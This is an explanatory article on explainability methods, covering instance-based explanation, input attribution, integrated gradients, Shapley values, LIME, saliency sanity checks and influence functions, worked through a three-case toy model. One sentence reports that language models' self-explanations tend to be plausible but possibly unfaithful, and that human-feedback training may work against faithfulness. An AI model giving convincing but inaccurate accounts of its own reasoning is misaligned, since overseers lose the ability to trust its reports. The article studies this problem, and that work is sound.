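# Instance-based and input-attribution explanations of model predictions, and how in-context learning joins them

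## What are the two ways to explain a prediction by data?

A machine-learning model is a program that a computer fits to examples, and usually nobody can tell from an output alone why the model produced it. Two large families of explainability methods use data to explain outputs. Instance-based explanation presents past cases, usually examples from the model's training. Input attribution scores each part of the current input for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers long had little reason to study the two together, because the past cases were separate from the current input, but with a language model, a user can put past cases into the input.

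### Training, inference and prompts

In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* an example is one row of features (the input variables), possibly with a label (the answer). A toy problem, the three-case example, has two features and a number for a label:

| Case | First feature | Second feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Query | 2 | 1 | ? |

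The model here is about as simple as models get. It multiplies the first feature by a number w₁ and the second by a number w₂, and adds the results. Those two numbers, the weights, are the model's parameters: the values that training sets. (Linear models normally have a constant term as well. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short.)

Training searches for parameter values that bring the predictions close to the labels. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, here as the sum of the squared errors on the three cases. With both weights at 0 the model always predicts 0, which misses A by 1 and C by 2, so the loss is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. At weights (0, 0) the slopes are −6 and −4, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers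 it faster. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient moves the weights to (0.6, 0.4) and cuts the loss from 5 to 1.32. After enough steps the weights settle at the least-squares solution, 4/3 and 1/3, where the model misses each case by a third, the loss is 1/3 and no small change improves it.

Inference means using the trained model on a new case without changing its weights. For the query (2, 1), the model computes 4/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.

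Large language models have parameters, a loss and a gradient too, only far more of everything. They read and write text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide written for the US Congress. Training adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token. At inference, the user supplies a text, the prompt, and the model continues it. A prompt can look like this:

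> dog → chien
> house → maison
> bread →

A capable model will continue with "pain", although nobody has told it to translate. This is called in-context learning, a term that took on its present meaning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the report on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. Each completed line is a demonstration, and the unfinished line is the query. In-context learning happens at inference time and leaves the parameters unchanged (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens, which usually meant 10 to 100 demonstrations; later models have room for hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The word "learning" somewhat overstates what happens. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. With the French words it must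 be mostly recognition, since nobody could work out "pain" from "chien" and "maison".

### Past cases and present features

We can ask two questions about where the prediction of 3 came from. The first is which feature of the query produced it. To answer this, we look at the query's two values, (2, 1), and what the model does with each. The second is which past cases produced it. The weights 4/3 and 1/3 are a compromise between cases A, B and C, and different cases would generally have led to different weights and a different prediction. Both questions are reasonable, and answering one does not answer the other.

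Instance-based explanation uses past cases to explain a prediction. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally using a relevance metric R, a function that assigns a number to any pair of instances. The explanation is the training instance z for which R(query, z) is largest. The query is paired with the model's predicted output rather than the correct one because the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

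The definition leaves R open, and the explanation depends heavily on which R is used. A simple choice is to measure closeness by the negative squared distance between the two sets of features. On the three-case example, this gives −2 for A, −4 for B and −1 for C, so C is the explanation. Other choices use the model's internal representations or its gradients. Hanawa and colleagues tested fourteen metrics and got very uneven results.

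They list four kinds of instance that researchers have used in such explanations. A spam filter makes them easy to picture:

- Similar instances resemble the query. The user sees old messages with almost the same wording, all of them labelled spam.
- Harmful instances made the model worse, like a legitimate newsletter that somebody once labelled as spam by mistake.
- Contrasting instances show how the prediction could have come out differently, for example a version of the message that would have passed the filter.
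- Irregular instances fit badly with the rest of the data, such as the one message in a language that hardly occurs elsewhere in the set.

The contrasting kind doesn't fit the list well, because the altered message (a counterfactual explanation) doesn't have to be in the training set or exist anywhere else.

Input attribution instead produces a score for each part of the input. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, define it for text. Given input tokens x₁ to xₙ and an output y, an attribution method computes a score S(xᵢ) for how strongly each token xᵢ contributes to y. The query (2, 1) gets two scores. The spam message gets one per token, which an interface can show as highlighting, with "prize" and "click" in the darkest shade. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,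 therefore calls these highlight explanations. Input attribution is also commonly called feature attribution.

According to Ye and colleagues, instance-based explanation uses the training data, while input attribution uses the immediate input during inference. They say this difference is why researchers have studied the two somewhat separately. Surveys still sort the field this way. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides methods for explaining a finished model into example-based and feature-based ones. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), example-based methods are less common than attribution in everyday work with language, though people do use them to audit datasets and find bugs.

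In-context learning upsets the division, because it moves the cases. Here are A, B, C and the query again, as a prompt:

> 1, 0 → 1
> 0, 1 → 0
> 1, 1 → 2
> 2, 1 →

Now all four lines are input, so a method that could previously score only the query's two features can also score case C, without access to a training set. Ye and colleagues point out that in-context learning always puts the training examples in the input, so an attribution study of a prompt is also a new kind of instance-based explanation. The scores now have to reflect how the model got the rule from the demonstrations, as well as how it applied the rule to the query.

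The demonstrations in a prompt are "training examples" only in a loose sense, however, because they do not change any weights. Input attribution still cannot measure the influence of the billions of tokens that did set the weights, even though those tokens shape how the model uses the demonstrations. A language model need not treat the four lines above as a least-squares problem, for example. The rule "first feature, plus the product of the two" fits A, B and C perfectly and gives 4 for the query instead of 3. Which rule a model tends to use depends on its training, and that tendency is not contained in any line of the prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists assigning credit to specific demonstrations as one of four open difficulties in attribution for language models.

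### The leave-one-out effect

A natural way to test whether an item mattered to a prediction is to remove it and compute the output again. The resulting change in the output is the item's leave-one-out effect. The item can be a feature, a training example or a demonstration, so the idea applies to both families of explanation, but recomputing the output involves quite different steps for each kind of item.

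Setting the first feature of the query to 0 lowers the prediction from 3 to 1/3 and takes one extra run of the model. Zero is a reasonable stand-in for "absent" in this small model, but it is less obvious what absence would be for a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph. If we restore the feature and instead delete case C from the training set, we have to retrain the model to see any change, because C affects the prediction only through the weights. Training on A and B alone gives weights of 1 and 0, and the prediction falls from 3 to 2.

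A demonstration is as easy to remove as a feature, because it only requires deleting a line and running the model again. One task that Ye and colleagues use is pure recall, with prompts like "a → 6, g → 3, w → 5, g →". If the second pair is removed, the model can only guess, because no other pair links g to a number, but removing the first or third pair leaves the answer in the prompt.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every training example means retraining the model once per example. With three cases, this takes a minute by hand. Retraining a model with 175 billion parameters once for every document in its training set is impractical, so at that scale researchers estimate the effect instead.

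Leave-one-out can also understate the influence of duplicated cases. If the training set held case C twice, the prediction for the query would be 3.2, and deleting one copy would lower it only to 3. The measured effect of C would shrink from 1 to 0.2, yet the two copies together would matter as much as C did before, since deleting both would lower the prediction to 2. A small leave-one-out effect can therefore mean either that an item was irrelevant or that another item made it redundant.

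### Faithful and plausible

The model gives the first feature four times the weight of the second, so it would be wrong to explain the 3 by saying that the model adds the two features (2 + 1 = 3). That explanation is short, yields the right number, and agrees with the recorded outcomes of A and C. But it fails for a query of (0, 3), where adding the features gives 3 and the model would output 1.

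*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The addition story is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every multiplication that GPT-3 performs on one prompt would be faithful but implausible, because nobody could follow it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also states that an explanation can have either property without the other, and notes that plausibility varies with the user's knowledge and biases. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the user, because it concerns the relation between the explanation and the model.

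An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because a method can produce convincing explanations without using the model. For example, the closeness metric that picked case C compares only features and ignores the weights, so it would still have picked C if training had gone wrong and left both weights at 0. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. It is trained to resemble human explanations, which doesn't guarantee that its output matches how the model works. Language models that explain their own answers may have the same problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that such self-explanations are plausible by default and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful ones.

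How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in this case. An implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

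People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the punctuation, but none of the highlights reflects how the model decided. Sun treats this kind of practical benefit as a third quality, utility, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

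We probably can't expect an explanation to be completely faithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and with a complicated model the omission will matter for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

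## How is a prediction attributed to parts of its input?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that input attribution has no unique solution, because there is one output and there may be thousands of parts, so infinitely many lists of scores add up to the same total. Each method must therefore define what counts as a contribution. Most of these definitions give the same scores on the three-case example because the model is linear, but they give different scores on slightly harder functions.

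### Erasure and gradients

Erasure is the leave-one-out effect of a part of the input:

> erasure score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

For the query (2, 1), with 0 standing for "absent", the first feature scores 3 − 1/3 = 8/3 and the second scores 3 − 8/3 = 1/3. For images, the method is usually called occlusion, and a grey square covers one region at a time. For a language model, f is typically the probability of a particular next token. Deleting a token would shift the position of every later token, so Ye and colleagues leave it in place and block attention to it (attention is the mechanism that passes information between tokens).

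Erasure takes one run of the model per part. A gradient covers all the parts in a single backward pass through the network. This is the gradient of the output rather than the loss, with one slope per input feature instead of one per parameter. In the three-case model the slopes are just the weights, 4/3 and 1/3. A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its embedding, so each token has many slopes. The gradient norm adds up their sizes:

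> gradient norm of token xᵢ = Σₖ |∂f/∂xᵢₖ|

This measures how sensitive the output is to a token, without saying in which direction. Sensitivity also differs from contribution. The queries (2, 1) and (200, 1) have the same gradient, although the first feature accounts for far more of the output in the second query. Multiplying by the input takes care of that:

> input times gradient = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

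The scores are now 8/3 and 1/3, the same as with erasure. For a token, the multiplication is the dot product of its embedding and its gradient.

### Integrated gradients

The slope at the input can be misleading when the function bends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient and input times gradient give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Flat stretches like this are common in neural networks, many of which are built largely from max(0, ·) units, known as ReLUs.

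Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to average the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input, and then multiply by the distance travelled:

> IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the line runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1.

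In practice a computer evaluates the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the user can check the sum and use more points if it doesn't match.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. One axiom, sensitivity, applies when the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs. It requires a non-zero score for that feature, and the plain gradient violates it at x = 2. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise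 relevance propagation violate it because they pass scores back through the layers using their own rules. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms, but so do methods that follow other paths from the baseline. The straight line used by integrated gradients is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Wang and colleagues regard such axioms as desirable but possibly not enough to make an explanation useful.

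Integrated gradients also has a practical weakness. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the parts of the path where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately to the scores. The flat half contributes nothing in the one-feature example, but with many features, large positive and negative slopes can cancel in the output and still accumulate in the individual scores.

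### Compared with what?

For a linear model, integrated gradients reduces to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ, which makes the effect of the baseline easy to see. These are the scores for the query (2, 1), whose prediction is 3:

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| (2/3, 2/3), the average of A, B and C | 10/9 | 16/9 | 1/9 |
| (1, 1), the features of case C | 5/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

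All the rows are correct. The top row explains why the model predicts 3 rather than 0, and the bottom row explains why it predicts 3 rather than the 5/3 it gives for case C. The second feature scores 0 in the bottom row because the query and C have the same value for it, although the model still gives it a weight of 1/3. The claim that the second feature contributed nothing is therefore incomplete without the comparison it is based on.

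Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a near-zero output, such as a black image. With a black baseline, any pixel that is also black in the photograph always scores 0, so the dark parts of an object can't get any credit. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual word. They argue that this is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

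Erasure also has a baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing part. If a grey square replaces part of a photograph and the model was not trained on such images, some of the drop in its output may come from the square itself rather than from the loss of what was underneath.

### The Shapley value and LIME

The rival rule for the three cases, "first feature, plus the product of the two", predicts 4 for the query. Erasing the first feature lowers the prediction by 4, and erasing the second lowers it by 2. These scores add up to 6, which is more than the prediction itself, because erasing either feature removes the product, so the product is counted in full in both scores.

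The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

> φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [f(earlier features and xᵢ) − f(earlier features)]

If the first feature of the query goes in first, it adds 2, and then the second adds 2. In the other order, the second adds nothing and the first adds 4. The averages are 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second, which sum to 4, the total the two features add in either order.

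Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because n features have n! orders, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Practical methods therefore approximate them. The best known is KernelSHAP, often just called SHAP, according to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

LIME takes another route. It creates many versions of the input with some parts switched off, runs the model on each version, and fits a linear model to the outputs, usually giving more weight to versions close to the original:

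> g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent

The coefficients of LIME's linear fit are the scores. Under the product rule, the four on/off versions of the query have outputs of 0 (both off), 2 (first only), 0 (second only) and 4 (both on). With equal weighting, the best linear fit has coefficients 3 and 1 and a constant of −1/2. It misses all four outputs by 1/2 because no linear model can reproduce a product, and a LIME user who looks only at the coefficients will not see this error.

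Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on one more function, the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3). Here are all the methods side by side, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one:

| Method | Three-case model at (2, 1), output 3 | Product rule at (2, 1), output 4 | Smaller of the two at (1, 3), output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 8/3, 1/3 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
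| Gradient | 4/3, 1/3 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Input times gradient | 8/3, 1/3 | 4, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3, 1/3 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 8/3, 1/3 | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LIME, equal weighting | 8/3, 1/3 | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last column, integrated gradients credits only the number that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value splits the credit because neither number could have produced the 1 alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which all these methods fit a simple model to f near the input, but differ in how they define "near" and measure the fit. Under this framework, two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

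### The randomisation test

Attribution scores for a photograph are usually shown as a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. A map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks plausible, whether or not it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for that dependence. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map each time. If a map explains what the model learned, it should change when the weights are randomised. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

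The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces crisp maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the ReLUs, stayed almost the same even after every layer was randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Integrated gradients and input times gradient fell in between. The outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores almost immediately lost any correlation with the originals. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input.

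An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported more bluntly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for integrated gradients to how it was measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and against a black baseline they score 0 for any network. Those shared zeros pushed the correlation to nearly 1. Without them it fell to about 0.4, roughly the result of multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When the signs of the scores were kept, it fell to 0. This answers one criticism of integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and Taly say explicitly that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

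Other critics questioned the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed that the digit is the only object in a digit image, so a map for an untrained network may reasonably highlight it too. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps covered both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

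Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, such as a patch of grass, randomising the upper layers can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. And because maps score higher the more they change, maps of pure noise score very well. Guided backpropagation did badly on their version of the test, but when they covered up regions of the image, its scores predicted the effect clearly better than those of the gradient or integrated gradients. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names the general difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*: when an explanation scores poorly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model, and most tests can't show which.

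So failing the test on one task doesn't prove that a method is faulty, and passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. But none of these replies refute the objection to judging maps by eye, since an edge detector can also produce a convincing map.

### On language models

A language model predicts its answer one token at a time. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a separate classification, whose input includes the tokens generated so far. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 lists of attribution scores, and every list after the first includes scores for tokens the model generated earlier.

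"Compared with what?" now applies to the output too. Ye and colleagues use contrastive scores, which for erasure and input times gradient take this form:

> contrastive score of xᵢ = S(xᵢ, chosen token) − S(xᵢ, rejected token)

In the prompt that translates "dog" and "house" into French and then asks for "bread", the word "bread" would make both the French "pain" and the German "Brot" more likely. Much of its score should therefore cancel when we ask why the model chose "pain" over "Brot", while "chien" and "maison" should keep their scores.

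Researchers still use the older methods as of 2026. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with input times gradient, a gradient-based Shapley approximation, LIME and occlusion. It is less clear how well the older methods work. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue that most of them suit encoder models, which process a finished text, and that their linear approximations miss much of what happens in generation. HETA adds second derivatives, which capture how slopes change, and Pramanik and Bastian report that its scores are consistently more faithful.

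Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that a common test for comparing attribution methods favors those that give words higher scores on average. The test uses each word's score as the probability of keeping that word, blanks out the words not kept, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Methods with higher average scores look better because they keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat integrated gradients, which kept 18.

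Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same expected share of words, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. When the test kept the high-scoring words, the gradient methods preserved the output better than random scores did, averaging about 0.50 against 0.43 on one model and 0.46 against 0.37 on the other. When it removed those words, integrated gradients beat random scores on one model (0.86 against 0.78) and tied with them on the other (0.50 each). Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half the words. The model may need a lot of context, or the methods may rank the top words wrongly, and Huang and Chan can't say which. In one of their examples, a negative review with the phrase "very little positive", several methods picked out "positive" and missed the words that reverse it, which suggests that the methods misrank words at least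 sometimes.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between the methods and the changes people care about. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, while users want to know what would happen if a whole word were different. Erasing a word makes the larger change but produces inputs unlike the training data. One solution is to train the model on masked text from the start, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

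Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are accurate. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient to features inside a language model, then measured the effects of changing those features directly. Closer agreement between the methods did not mean a closer match to the measured effects. A more elaborate formula does not guarantee better scores either. When Ye and colleagues looked for the decisive demonstration in a prompt, the plain gradient norm often beat integrated gradients.

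### Why the model weighs a feature as it does

Even perfectly accurate scores leave out much of how a model reaches its prediction. The scores 3 and 1 for the product rule do not show that it contains a product, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses neither interactions between features nor the logic of the network.

The scores also don't show where the weights came from. Training the three-case model on just two cases instead, (1, 0) with outcome 4/3 and (0, 1) with outcome 1/3, again gives least-squares weights of 4/3 and 1/3. In the original model, these weights are a compromise between three cases that it fits imperfectly, while in the new one they reproduce two cases exactly. But the two models compute the same function, so every method in the table above gives them identical scores for any query, whatever the baseline, and no study of the query could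 reveal which cases produced the weights.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the method showed that the network was treating "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. This is plainly a flaw, and a useful one to discover. Perhaps the name happened to occur mostly in yes/no questions during training, but we would have to check the training questions to know.

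## How is a prediction traced to training examples, and how accurate is the result?

Searching the training questions for "charles" would show what the model had a chance to learn from, but not which questions changed its answer. Training data attribution tries to find those. It scores each training example for how much it contributed to an output, and the most direct score is the leave-one-out effect. These are the possible deletions in the three-case example, with the model retrained each time:

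| Case removed | Weights after retraining | Prediction for the query | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/3, 1/3 | 3 | |
| A | 2, 0 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1, 0 | 2 | −1 |

Deleting A raises the prediction because A was keeping the first weight lower. Deleting B changes both weights, but the changes cancel for the query (2, 1), so the prediction stays the same. For the query (1, 0), deleting B would lower the prediction from 4/3 to 1. An example's influence score therefore depends on the query.

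*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats removing training examples and retraining the model as the gold standard for attribution, but infeasible to compute exactly. Most methods in the field are ways to avoid this retraining.

### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied a formula from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Statisticians had worked on the formula since the 1970s, mostly with small datasets (one well-known paper used 24 cases and 10 parameters).

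The idea is to make the removal gradual. Let training minimise the average loss plus a little extra of one example's loss:

> θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training and gives the actual parameters, θ̂. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which has the same effect as deleting z. The influence function is the slope at ε = 0.

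To find it, write R for the average loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

> ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

If ε is small, the parameters change by a small amount Δ. A first-order expansion approximates the gradient at the new point as the gradient at the old point plus HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how fast each component of the gradient changes as each parameter changes.

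> ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

The expansion also produces a term in ε times Δ, which is small enough to drop. The first term is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum, so

> Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

An output f then changes by roughly its own gradient times Δ. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimate for removing z:

> change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient on the right measures how strongly z pulled on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, accounting for how the other examples constrain them, and the gradient on the left converts the parameter change into a change in the output. Koh and Liang usually take f to be the loss on a test example, but f can be any differentiable output.

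For case A, the model predicts 4/3 and the recorded outcome is 1, so the gradient of A's squared error is (2/3, 0). The Hessian of the summed loss has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), and its inverse has rows (1/3, −1/6) and (−1/6, 1/3). (Using the sum instead of the average takes care of the 1/n.) Multiplying the inverse by the gradient gives a move of (2/9, −1/9). The gradient of the prediction is the query itself, (2, 1), so the estimated change is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. The same steps for B and C give 0 and −1/3:

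| Case removed | True change | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by 1 − leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1/3 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1/3 | −1 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are too small by a factor of three. The formula measures the slope at full weight and assumes that it stays the same down to zero weight. If case A has weight w in the loss and the others keep a weight of 1, the prediction for the query is (5w + 4)/(2w + 1). Its slope is −1/3 at w = 1 but −3 at w = 0, so most of the change happens at low weights, where the curve is steeper than the formula assumes.

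Linear regression has an exact correction, shown in the last column. A case's leverage is how much the model's prediction for it would rise if its recorded outcome rose by 1. In the three-case example, every case has a leverage of 2/3. Each case pulls the fit toward itself, so its error is smaller when it is in the training set than when it is left out. Dividing by 1 − 2/3 corrects for this.

The estimates were in the right order partly because the three leverages happen to be equal. When leverages differ, the influence function understates the effect of high-leverage cases most and can rank them too low. The average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of cases, so with two weights and 10,000 cases the problem almost disappears. This is less reassuring for a neural network with more parameters than training examples. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*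 (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) points to recent work on accuracy guarantees and corrections for convex problems, which include linear regression, but training a deep network is not a convex problem.

The Hessian is also a practical obstacle because, for a billion parameters, it would have a billion times a billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using an iterative method to compute H⁻¹∇f(query) once, where each step takes about as much compute as a gradient. They then take one dot product per training example.

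"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared its estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86. That test used a network with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the data because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation.

In one case study, they trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, after deliberately deleting 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's weights were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But when influence scores were computed for one of the wrongly classified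 children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Comparing gradients

The simplest way to deal with the Hessian is to leave it out. Charpiat and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the similarity of two inputs by comparing their gradients with respect to the parameters. Hanawa and colleagues test two versions that use the gradients of the loss:

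> gradient dot product = ∇L(query)ᵀ ∇L(z)
>
> gradient cosine = the same, divided by the lengths of both gradients

In the three-case example, the loss gradient for a query paired with its own prediction is zero, so the dot products use the gradient of the prediction instead. They are 4/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −2 for C. The signs for A and C are right, but B gets a positive score even though deleting it changes nothing. B's gradient points in a direction that matters for the query, but the first weight would move the other way and cancel the effect, which only the Hessian captures.

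TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, tracks the effect of training examples throughout training rather than only at its end. Each step of gradient descent is a sum of updates from individual examples, so we can calculate how each update changes the output. In the first step from weights of 0, with a step size of 0.1, the prediction for the query rises from 0 to 1.6. Case A contributes 0.4 of this increase, B contributes nothing and C contributes 1.2. TracIn adds up these contributions, in practice at a few saved checkpoints.

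Once the weights have settled, the three pushes cancel, but none of them is zero. Further training would therefore keep adding to C's total and subtracting from A's and B's, even though the model would no longer change.

### Training on many subsets

Leave-one-out compares the full training set with sets that lack one example. Other methods look at smaller sets too. With three cases there are only eight possible training sets:

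| Training cases | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 3 |
| A, B | 2 |
| A, C | 3 |
| B, C | 4 |
| A, B, C | 3 |

(One case can't determine two weights. The table assumes gradient descent from weights of 0, which on case C alone ends at weights of 1 and 1.)

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training examples, usually to divide the model's accuracy among them. If we divide the prediction of 3 instead, averaging each example's contribution over every order gives A 2/3, B 1/6 and C 13/6. A's score is positive, although A lowers the prediction in the leave-one-out test. Both results are correct, because A adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes last, and leave-one-out measures its effect only in the last position. Someone dividing a payment among data owners may prefer the Shapley value,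 since the scores add up to the whole prediction, but someone about to delete A needs the leave-one-out score.

A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the output from a list of the examples in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022. They train many models on random subsets, record the outputs, and fit one coefficient per training example. Fitted to all eight rows above, the formula is

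> prediction ≈ 1/2 + 3/4 (if A is in) + 1/4 (if B is in) + 9/4 (if C is in)

For the full training set this gives 3.75 instead of 3. A sum of separate contributions can't represent how A raises the prediction on its own but lowers it when B and C are both in the training set.

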